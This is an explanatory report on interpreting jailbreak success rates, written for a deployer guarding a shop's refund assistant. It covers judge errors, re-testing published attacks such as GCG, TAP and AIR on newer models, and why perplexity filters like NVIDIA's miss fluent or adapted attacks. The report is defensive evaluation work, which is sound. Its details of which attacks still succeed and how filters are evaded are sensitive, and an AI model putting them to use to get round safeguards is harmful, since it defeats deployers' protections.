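*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against human labels for 6,642 replies and found that they did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier had agreed with people 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set, but here it agreed with them only 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain requests and 58% on another's.

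The difference is probably due mainly to how the replies were chosen. Another automated judge had already flagged all 6,642 as harmful, and people disagreed on 5,205 of them. (The paper gives the right counts but swaps the percentages.) The set therefore leaves out the plain refusals that make up much of an ordinary test and keeps many replies that are likely to fool a judge. Mu's figures are the better guide to a test with one try per request. A long search produces replies more like those in the harder set, because it continues until one gets past the judge.

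False successes also accumulate with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, and its mistakes are independent, 50 tries will produce at least one false success on 39.5% of requests even if the model never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of Best-of-N, an attack that resamples a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters. In one comparison on a small Google model, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Human checks are therefore most needed for high published rates that combine many tries per request with an automated judge.

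### Correcting a rate for judge errors

A reader who knows how often a judge errs can correct the rate. Suppose a paper allows one try per request and reports 60%, and its judge catches 95% of true successes but also accepts 20% of failures. If x is the true rate, the judge accepts 0.95x + 0.20(1 − x) of the replies. Setting this equal to 0.60 gives x = 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. In general:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

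*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction matters most when the observed rate is low. With the same judge, an observed 25% implies a true rate of about 7%, and an observed 20% implies a true rate of zero. When the true rate is above 80%, the observed rate is too low, because the judge produces more false negatives than false positives.

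The judge's error rates have to be estimated from human-labelled replies. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 were needed for an interval less than ten points wide. Borrowing the rates from another paper is risky. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), error rates measured on one model can bias the corrected figure for another, and the bias grows as the judge gets closer to guessing, because the formula's denominator shrinks towards zero. If the paper allowed many tries, the labels also have to cover the whole procedure, including the choice of the best reply.

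### When two rates can be compared

Deployers often want to compare rates to choose a supplier or to see whether a filter helped. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many such comparisons have no sound basis. They treat an ASR as an estimate that extends beyond the test itself, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients. To say what the ASR estimates, researchers need a probabilistic threat model. This consists of the success criteria, which the judge only approximates; a distribution of the goals attackers pursue, of which the test requests are only a sample; and the conditions of the attack.

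| Component | Typical jailbreak paper | The shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | The model gives real help with a harmful request | The assistant refunds an order that the returns policy excludes, or reveals another customer's details |
| Distribution of goals | A list of requests for things like malware or threats | Mostly false refund claims, weighted by how often customers try each kind, and a few attempts to get an address |
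| Attack conditions | Direct access to the model, sometimes including its weights, and a large budget | A logged-in account, the chat window, the shop's system prompt and filters, and a few dozen tries |

The first test of a comparison is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The comparison of 392 tries with one failed this test, as would comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. The shop would make the same mistake if it compared one supplier's success rate per message with another's rate per conversation.

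The second test is measurement validity, or whether each rate measures what it is said to measure. A rate can fail this test because of the requests used to produce it. Among the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused from an earlier study, one supposedly harmful request asked for tips on adult dating apps. They also judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The original study had reported that this category had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%.

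The judge can also make two success rates misleading to compare, even if the same judge produced both. In one worked example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. A deployer comparing these rates would choose the first system, even though the attack works equally well on both.

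Unlike most jailbreak researchers, the shop hardly needs a judge for its most important goal, because its refund database records whether money went out on an order that did not qualify. It could have staff try false claims on a test copy of the assistant and count the refunds. That test would be narrow, but it would match the shop's threat model far better than a success rate for malware requests. A person or a model would still need to judge embarrassing or abusive text.

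Few papers report enough information to meet the framework's requirements. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were often ambiguous, and they had to run new experiments because the saved data were insufficient to answer their questions. Most deployers will not run new experiments, but they can still use the two tests to reject a bad comparison, even if they can't repair it.

### One success proves that a weakness exists

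The exact rate often hardly matters, because one success proves that a weakness exists and an attacker needs only one. People often test systems to find examples of failure, not to measure how common they are, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such tests from their criticism. If a tester gets the shop's assistant to reveal a stranger's address, the shop should restrict what the order tool returns, whether the trick works half the time or once in a thousand tries.

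Showing that an attack can work takes less evidence than showing how often it works. One successful reply is enough if a person has checked it and the system and date are known, though the result may not hold after the model changes. A high ASR doesn't guarantee many real successes. The low-resource-language attack scored 96% by keyword matching, but the model judge rejected most of the replies counted as successes. Nor does a failed attack prove that a weakness is absent. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when asked once, but by the model judge's count it had answered half of them after 100 tries.

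Existence claims are much less useful for choosing between options. Researchers have found a successful attack on nearly every model they have tested seriously, so one more example won't help the shop choose a supplier, decide whether a new filter is worth its cost or estimate its likely losses. For those decisions, the shop needs success rates measured under conditions close to its own.

### Questions to ask of any attack success rate

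The right-hand column answers each question for GCG's 46.9% on GPT-4, the figure behind the shop's higher loss estimate.

| Question | GCG on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| What counted as a success, and who or what decided? | A reasonable attempt at the request, which may take human judgement |
| How often does the judge wrongly accept a failure? | The paper gives no error rate |
| Does the rate count replies or requests, and how many tries did each request get? | Requests, with up to four strings each |
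| How well does the plain request do with the same number of tries? | 8.0% for the plain request, with no figure for asking it four times |
| Does the rate describe the best setting, the average or any setting that worked? | Any of the four strings; the best of the three short ones scored 34.5% |
| Which goals did the researchers test? | 388 harmful requests, none of them for a refund |
| What access did the attacker have, and which defences were in place? | Weights of other open models to make the strings, then queries to GPT-4, without the shop's system prompt, filters or refund checks |
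| Which model did they attack, and when? | GPT-4 as it stood in mid-2023 |
| Does the decision need proof that the attack can work, or an estimate of how often? | The result proves that it worked then; the shop's loss estimate needs a frequency |

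## How to check whether an old result holds for the model in use

GCG's 46.9% was measured on GPT-4 in mid-2023, and the shop's assistant runs on a newer model. The old figure overstates the risk if the newer model resists the attack, and understates it if attackers have since found better methods or if a jailbreak of a stronger model gets them more useful output. Two large tests from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well published attacks still work, probably largely because the researchers chose different models.

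### Eleven attacks on eight open models

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download. MLCommons, an industry group that develops shared AI benchmarks, released the benchmark in October. The researchers sent each system 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy, first in plain form and then rewritten with known single-message attacks. They report results for 11 attacks and left out a twelfth because of a problem with the judge.

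Across the eight systems, the average share of unsafe replies rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack with old jailbreaks. The three smaller systems got worse by about 21 points on average, while the five larger ones taken together barely changed. Three of the larger systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Testing those three only with old jailbreaks would have made them look safer than testing them with plain requests.

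The researchers' data can't distinguish between three possible explanations for this. The model may have failed to understand the disguised request, the judge may have failed to read a disguised answer, or the model may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused. Only the last is a real defence, and it may not work against a form the model hasn't seen.

The evidence for a difference between small and large models is tentative. Gemma 4 31B is at the boundary between the two groups, and counting it as small would cut that group's average from 21 points to below 16. The researchers also chose the attack settings that worked best on three models, two of them small. One of those two, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the three small models in the final test, and they acknowledge its result may be too high.

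The absolute rates are even less reliable. The researchers kept only requests that at least two of twelve systems had answered unsafely in an earlier screening, so 11.08% is not the failure rate for typical harmful requests. Their judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies in a human-labelled set. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies in the benchmark, about twice as many as it did. Its error rate on safe replies in the benchmark must therefore be lower, but nobody has measured it.

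While preparing the attacks, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published success rates. They don't say which or how many. They blame differing definitions of success, newer models that resist old attacks, and attacks optimised for one model that transferred poorly to others.

### Thirty rebuilt attacks on ten models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, reproduced published attacks much more successfully. They used AI agents to write working code for 30 attacks from other researchers' papers, published between October 2023 and December 2025. They first ran each attack under conditions close to those in its paper. The success rates averaged 0.26 points above the published ones, though individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above.

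They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same list of requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Twenty of the attacks succeeded on at least 50% of requests against six or more models, and thirteen reached 70% against six or more.

| | MLCommons | Jailbreak Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open-weight models, most of them recent | Ten open and closed models, most of them older, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B |
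| Attacks | Eleven, chosen to cover different mechanisms | Thirty, from papers that reported results on either of two popular request lists |
| Tuning | Settings chosen on three models, then fixed | Each paper's own settings; six attacks revise their prompts using the target's replies |
| Attempts | One message, with no follow-up | Each paper's own budget; five attacks use several turns |
| Judge | Several models that score whether a reply endorses or enables harm | GPT-4o |

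The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. An attack can reach a 50% success rate on six of the ten models Fang and colleagues tested without working on either of the two newest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Every attack scored at least 50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only GPT-OSS-120B appears in both studies, and its results are similar in each. Fang and colleagues report an average success rate of 9.13% on it, and MLCommons found that attacks raised its rate of unsafe replies by 3.3 percentage points.

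*Jailbreak Foundry* also allowed its attacks more attempts. One can rewrite a request up to 20 times, while the MLCommons attacks could not be adapted after a refusal. MLCommons also included weaker attacks for coverage. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text. As with Unit 42's averages, the weak attacks pull the overall rate below what a sensible attacker can achieve.

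The difference in judging probably matters less here, because MLCommons tuned its judge to miss few unsafe replies, which should have raised its rates. Someone would have to run the same attacks on both sets of models to settle how much each difference matters.

Results for a single newer model are more useful to a deployer than either average. The table compares the results of five of the rebuilt attacks on an older model, under their papers' conditions, with their results on GPT-5.1 in the common test. The requests and judges sometimes differ between the two columns.

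| Attack | Published | Older model | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | November 2023 | 42% on GPT-4 | 0% |
| TAP (rewriting by an attacker model) | December 2023 | 86% on GPT-4o | 0% |
| AIR (structured text over several turns) | October 2024 | 100% on GPT-4o | 78% |
| AIM (disguised wording) | June 2025 | 88% on GPT-4 | 0% |
| JAIL-CON-CIT (disguised wording) | October 2025 | 90.6% on GPT-4o | 94% |

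The age of a paper is a poor guide to whether its attack still works. If the shop had copied TAP's 86% into its register and then moved to GPT-5.1, the entry would have been badly out of date. But if it had assumed that every attack from 2024 was obsolete, it would have missed AIR. AIM is newer than AIR but had no effect on GPT-5.1.

### How much effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which NIST cited under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds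 of harmful request, in every system it had tested.

The fortyfold increase comes from one pair of systems and from requests about biological misuse, which developers defend against especially heavily. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Developers have little reason to defend specially against false refund claims, so the shop should assume that a jailbreak in its case would take closer to 10 minutes.

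A deployer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to how much effort the developer puts into them.

A deployer can't judge a model's safeguards by how recent it is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's July estimates of what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Every attack the researchers ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and they found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000.

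Attacks are also getting easier to carry out. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Less skilled attackers can also get help from agents like those of Fang and colleagues, which took 28 minutes on average to turn a paper into working code. For eight of the 30 attacks, the agents had only the paper to work from. If the shop's threat model lists specialist programming skill as a requirement for an attack, that requirement may now be wrong even if the attack's success rate hasn't changed.

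### What an attacker gets from a successful jailbreak

Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, because the model has to decode a cipher or keep up a role while it works on the problem. Deployers could once find this somewhat reassuring. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured the loss for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. At that setting, Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without one on all five sets.

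An upgrade can therefore increase the harm from an attack even if its success rate stays the same. It may also make an attack work that used to fail. Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and Maple and colleagues suspect that encoding attacks scored low in their benchmark partly because some models couldn't understand the disguised requests.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so the results show how much of the model's capability an attacker keeps after getting through, but are little help in estimating the chance of getting through. The loss of capability may also be larger on tasks where the model has to act. In a preliminary test of such tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average. Even that loss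 would do little to protect the shop, because issuing a refund takes one simple tool call.

### Match the snapshot

The first step in checking an old result is to compare the exact model the researchers attacked with the exact model the deployer runs. Comparing product names is not enough, because a host can offer the same model under a different name. Maple and colleagues had a rule against testing any model that had helped write the attacks. They noticed only after running the benchmark that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had written prompts for one attack, was the same model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, a compressed version on their test list. They now plan to compare the underlying models instead of the hosts' names for them.

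An attack's success rate also depends on settings. Fang and colleagues rebuilt an attack called ISA in code that appeared to match the original, but their version succeeded on 56% of requests, compared with the 72% reported in the original paper. They suspect the difference comes from details such as how the software formats messages and how long a reply it allows. The shop should therefore record the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the randomness setting along with the model's identifier.

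If everything matches, the old result is direct evidence about the model, and the shop can then compare the defences. If the researchers attacked an earlier snapshot or named only a product, the result shows that this kind of attack has worked on a related model. That is a good reason to test the attack on the model in use, but not a basis for estimating how often it would succeed.

### Match the defences

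Researchers often attack a bare model, while a customer of the shop has to get past the supplier's filters, the shop's own guardrails and the refund tool's eligibility check. These defences can change even when the model does not. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how effective the final version was. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates and doesn't show whether the updates worked.

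Whether an old result holds also depends on how the deployer accesses the model. AISI warns that some interfaces lack safeguards that others have, so a result from a supplier's consumer chatbot may not apply to its API. If the shop hosts an open-weight model itself, it has only the filters it installs.

The simplest solution is to test a copy of the whole assistant that has the same API, system prompt, guardrails and tools as the live one, but uses invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money. The shop can then record separately whether the assistant agreed to a refund and whether the refund went through, since the eligibility check may block a refund that the model approved.

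### Run a small re-test

A re-test should include the attack named in the threat-model entry, rewritten for the shop's own risks, such as a false claim that a parcel never arrived. It should also include the same claims without the attack, and MLCommons' results show why this comparison matters. If the assistant wrongly refunds 11% of plain claims and 19% of claims made with the attack, the attack adds only eight percentage points, and the shop's bigger problem is that the assistant refunds false claims even without an attack.

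Testing a single attack is risky, because a model can resist most attacks and still fail badly against a few. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, 15 of the 30 attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. A tester who picked five of the 30 at random would have missed both of these stronger attacks about 69% of the time. Fang and colleagues recommend a small but varied set. The shop could try one attack each from role-play, structured text, disguised wording and multi-turn conversation.

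Before testing, the shop should decide what counts as a success and check whether its supplier's terms allow adversarial testing. MLCommons left out closed models partly because the terms of some hosted services may prohibit it.

The shop also has to decide what counts as one trial. The attacker in its threat model has a few dozen tries, so a trial should give the tester the same number, over one whole conversation or several. Counting each of fifty single messages as a trial would only measure how often a single message works.

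### Read the interval

If a deployer tries an old attack 50 times and it never succeeds, the true success rate could still be well above zero. An attack that works 2% of the time will fail all 50 trials in more than a third of such tests.

As with an attacker's repeated tries, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

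(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in every trial, its success rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 6% for 50 trials and 1% for 300. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce no successes less than one time in twenty. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

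The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if the shop counts each message as a trial but the attacker can send 36, again assuming the tries are independent.

| Trials with no success | Highest plausible rate per trial | Chance of at least one success in 36 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 88% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 66% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

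A small test can be enough to reject an old figure. If GCG's four strings still worked on 46.9% of requests, they would fail on all ten requests in fewer than one in 500 ten-request tests. Ten failures in a row would therefore justify removing the 46.9% figure from the register, but not replacing it with zero.

How many trials the shop needs depends on how much it could lose. If there were 20 refund attempts a day (an invented figure) and refunds were capped at €50, a 6% success rate would cost the shop up to €60 a day and a 1% rate up to €10. The extra 250 trials could rule out a loss of up to €50 a day. They are probably worth running if software can do it, but perhaps not if employees have to type out every conversation.

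If some trials succeed, the shop should report an interval instead of a single rate. Three successes in 50 is 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%. A second test could easily produce one success or six by chance, so the shop shouldn't conclude from such a change that a new filter helped or an update did damage.

All of this assumes independent trials. If the shop tests ten false claims five times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the claim, the 50 trials provide little more information than ten would. The highest plausible rate is then closer to 26% than to 6%. Writing more claims is usually better than repeating the same ones.

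### Why passing an old test set proves little

The interval covers only attacks like the ones in the test. A deployer that keeps using the same test set will probably see its results improve over time, even if its assistant is no safer against new attacks. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in tests of AI agents that do security work. They point to datasets for detecting network intrusions that became obsolete within two years but remained in use for more than a decade. Developers can also tune a model to a public test, either deliberately or by accident when the test's questions end up in the training data. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret partly for this reason.

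Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks fixed, so that results stay comparable over time, and adding new ones from recent sources. The shop could do the same with a fixed set of old attacks and a changing set of recent ones. The fixed set would mainly show whether an update had brought back an old weakness.

Neither group can stand in for an adaptive attacker, who reads each refusal and changes approach. A test set of public jailbreaks could have exposed the first of AISI's two systems, which a known jailbreak broke, but AISI's expert had to invent a new one for the second. The shop can get some evidence about adaptive attackers by giving a resourceful employee an afternoon to try to get an undeserved refund from the test copy by any means. If the employee fails, a more skilled or patient attacker might still succeed, since AISI's expert needed longer than an afternoon to break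 the second system.

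## Perplexity filters and the fluent attacks they miss

A filter can go out of date in the same way as a test set, because somebody chose its settings using the attacks known at the time. The perplexity filter, for example, blocks text that a language model predicts badly. Researchers proposed it in August 2023, a month after the GCG paper, to catch the unreadable suffixes that GCG produces. It can still catch them, but it does little against attacks written in ordinary sentences, which is probably how a customer who wants an undeserved refund will write.

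### What perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how improbable the actual tokens were. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, the paper that proposed the filter, use the standard definition:

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

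The text x has t tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i after processing the tokens before it. Perplexity also equals 1 divided by the t-th root of the product of these probabilities.

Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the third token had a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity would be 200. But in a text of 100 tokens with an overall perplexity of about 4, swapping in one such token would raise the perplexity only to about 4.5.

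Short texts get erratic perplexity scores. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) uses GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, and reports a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". One typo raised the score far more than reversing the meaning did. Scores also depend on the model that computes them, so a threshold means little unless that model is named.

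### From suffix attacks to a filter

Alon and Kamfonas used GCG's published code to generate 1,407 attack prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. The rest scored above 200, except for some that still ended in the row of exclamation marks from which the search starts. The researchers set those aside as harmless.

The researchers compared the perplexity of GCG attack prompts with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Most ordinary English scored much lower than the attacks, but some prompts scored ten times higher. These tended to be very short, or to contain code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A simple perplexity threshold would have blocked many honest users, so the researchers trained a small classifier that also used the prompt's length. Length helps because GCG prompts are fairly long, since they add a suffix to a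 complete request, while many of the high-scoring ordinary prompts were only a few words.

In the final test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas state this failure in the introduction to their 2023 paper, and they also point out that perplexity would not help detect an automated attack whose text scored the same as human writing.

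A month later, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a similar filter with five small open models. It caught every GCG prompt on four of them and 99% on the fifth. They then tried to evade the filter by having GCG search for suffixes that also had low perplexity. Some of these suffixes almost always passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% passed one that scored it in chunks of ten tokens. When they gave low perplexity more weight in the search, the attack soon succeeded less often than the plain request without a suffix.

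*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested an adaptive attack against a perplexity filter. The filter at first separated suffix attacks from natural prompts perfectly, but suffixes adapted to the filter had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts. The goal was only to make a model write the word "purple", so the result may not carry over to harmful requests. It does show that an attacker who knows about the filter can produce suffixes with low perplexity.

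### The two rules in NVIDIA's guardrail software

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a free library of filters that deployers can put around a language model. Its documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*, still online in October 2026, describes two rules based on perplexity scores from GPT-2 Large. NVIDIA's tutorial *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* described both rules in July 2024. The rules' thresholds are also the defaults in NVIDIA's server software.

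| | Prefix and suffix rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it flags | Messages of more than 20 words whose beginning or end has a perplexity above 1845.65 | Messages whose length divided by their perplexity is above 89.79 |
| Where the threshold comes from | The second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts | The average for jailbreaks from several public datasets |
| Detection rate | 49 of 50 GCG prompts | 31.19% of the jailbreaks in those datasets |
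| False positives | 0.04% | 7.44% |

The 98% detection rate in the first column comes from the way NVIDIA chose the threshold. A threshold set at the second-lowest of 50 scores will catch 49 of them, whatever the scores are. On new GCG prompts from the same source, the threshold should catch about 96% on average, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be as low as 91%.

Scoring the beginning and end separately is sensible because a single score for the whole message can miss an adversarial suffix. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50 and the 20-token suffix after it has a perplexity of 5,000. The whole message scores 500 (the square root of 50 × 5,000), half the 1,000 that worked best as a simple threshold for Alon and Kamfonas. The suffix alone is far above NVIDIA's threshold. The 20-word minimum prevents false alarms from short messages with a typo, such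 as the one about the film.

The length rule works in the opposite direction because perplexity is in the denominator, so longer and more predictable messages score higher. NVIDIA doesn't state the unit of length, so the table assumes characters. The messages in the table are invented.

| Message | Length | Perplexity | Length ÷ perplexity | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short false claim about a parcel | 300 | 40 | 7.5 | Passes |
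| Harmful request with a gibberish suffix | 200 | 2,000 | 0.1 | Passes |
| Long role-play jailbreak | 3,000 | 20 | 150 | Flagged |
| Complaint that quotes the returns policy in full | 3,000 | 15 | 200 | Flagged |

A message with a perplexity of 1845.65 would have to be about 166,000 characters long to trigger the length rule. That rule therefore flags long, fluent prose, while the other flags gibberish. NVIDIA introduces both by saying that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity, which explains only the gibberish rule.

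The length rule can catch some fluent attacks, since its data included hand-written jailbreaks, but by NVIDIA's count it misses more than two-thirds of them. It would also flag about 1,490 honest customers a day while catching six attackers, assuming the shop's invented traffic of 20,000 conversations a day, 20 of them attacks, with one message per conversation. The shop might see fewer false alarms, because NVIDIA found mislabelled examples and many system-like prompts among the false positives, and considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering. But the rule would flag a 300-character lie about a parcel only if its perplexity were below 3.4, and ordinary writing rarely scores that low.

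Both rules are for English only, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code, which matters to a shop that sells across Europe. The rules also fail open. If the server that computes the scores is down, the library logs the failure and lets every message through without returning an error to the application. A shop that doesn't monitor that server could go weeks without a filter and not know it.

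The current tutorial, NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, presents the rules as a "low-latency and low-cost alternative" to having a language model check each message. Its only attack example is a request with a GCG-style suffix, and its harmless example is a six-word question, which is too short for the prefix and suffix rule to examine. A deployer that followed the tutorial and dropped the language-model check would see both examples handled correctly, even though it might have removed its main protection against fluent attacks.

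NVIDIA also offers a newer detector that classifies messages by content rather than perplexity, so it can catch fluent attacks. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the content, and classifies it with a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* reports that it missed 4.35% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.42% of harmless prompts in a test on JailbreakHub. But JailbreakHub grew out of Shen and colleagues' 2023 study of jailbreak prompts in the wild, so the low miss rate is mostly evidence about old public prompts. A register entry that says only "NeMo Guardrails jailbreak detection" could refer to this detector or to the perplexity rules, which have very different weaknesses.

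### Why no threshold works on fluent text

A deployer has to set a perplexity threshold above the scores of nearly all its legitimate messages. A fluent attack scores in the same range as those messages, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also block a large share of customers.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured this overlap for documents that an attacker plants among the material a model reads. It used AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen attack document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter would have an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.548 on general-knowledge text. It was 0.197 on financial text, because the planted documents averaged a perplexity of 11.4 and the real ones 20.1. Blocking low-perplexity text instead would have removed the most readable of the real documents.

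The shop could easily have the same problem with product descriptions from third-party sellers. Honest sellers fill these with part numbers and abbreviations, while an attacker can use a language model to write a hidden instruction in fluent prose.

Google DeepMind's tests on its Gemini models fit this explanation. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

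*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a perplexity filter with other guardrails on the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The filter let through every prompt from five types of attack, including hand-written jailbreaks, translated requests and multi-turn conversations. It also let through 62% of the GCG prompts, even though researchers designed such filters to catch GCG. The team was promoting a rival guardrail and had little reason to tune this one well. They blame thresholds set on outside data, but a deployer that accepts a default threshold also gets one set on outside data. The shop shouldn't assume that NVIDIA's 98% applies to a different perplexity filter.

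### The August 2026 audit

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report the largest recent test of perplexity filtering on fluent jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, along with some of their own. They used these to test six input defences on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They ran the perplexity filter on 600 conversations at each of five thresholds, and it flagged none of the resulting 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

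This result follows partly from how the researchers chose the prompts. They set out to study semantic jailbreaks, which they define as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a filter that flags unusual perplexity should miss them. The audit confirms that it does, and that people can find working examples in public, but it can't show how common such prompts are among real attacks.

The 3,000 records are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only 100 prompts. About three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks were on one model, IBM's Granite 4.1. Four of the six models refused all 100 single-message prompts without any defence, so choosing one of those four would have protected a deployer from these prompts far better than the filter did.

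Pratap and colleagues tested their own detector rather than NVIDIA's rules. It examines windows of ten tokens, with ratio thresholds from 2 to 10. NVIDIA's length rule might have flagged some of the same prompts. In another part of the audit, a tenth of a prompt was about 40 tokens, so the prompts averaged roughly 400 tokens, or perhaps 1,600 characters. At that length, NVIDIA's rule flags any text with a perplexity below about 18.

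The filter flagged nothing in the audit, so it shouldn't have lowered the average success rate, but the rate was 13.33% with no defence and 11.53% with the filter. Chance may explain the gap. The paper also mentions 803 records that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered without a score above the threshold, but doesn't explain how this is consistent with zero flags.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that any threshold that worked would block most honest traffic. They give no distribution of scores for honest messages, so the measurements in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* support that claim better. The filter flagged nothing in the audit, even though the attackers did not know about it or try to evade it, so attackers who adapt are unlikely to do worse.

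The weakest part of the audit is its classification of older attacks, which groups PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG as attacks that produce statistically unusual strings. PAIR's output is normally readable prose, because a language model writes it. The AutoDAN that the audit cites evolves hand-written jailbreak templates, and every AutoDAN prompt in Zhang and Hu's comparison passed the perplexity filter. A deployer that copied the audit's grouping would wrongly assume that the filter stops both attacks.

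The grouping is partly defensible for AutoDAN. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) found in *LatentBreak* that a filter that slides a ten-token window along the prompt can detect attacks with long templates, because it picks out the stretch with the highest perplexity instead of averaging over the whole prompt. Length may explain part of this, since a longer prompt has more windows and so more chances for one to score high. Another attack from 2023 is also called AutoDAN. Yi and colleagues describe it as building a suffix token by token while also optimising for readability.

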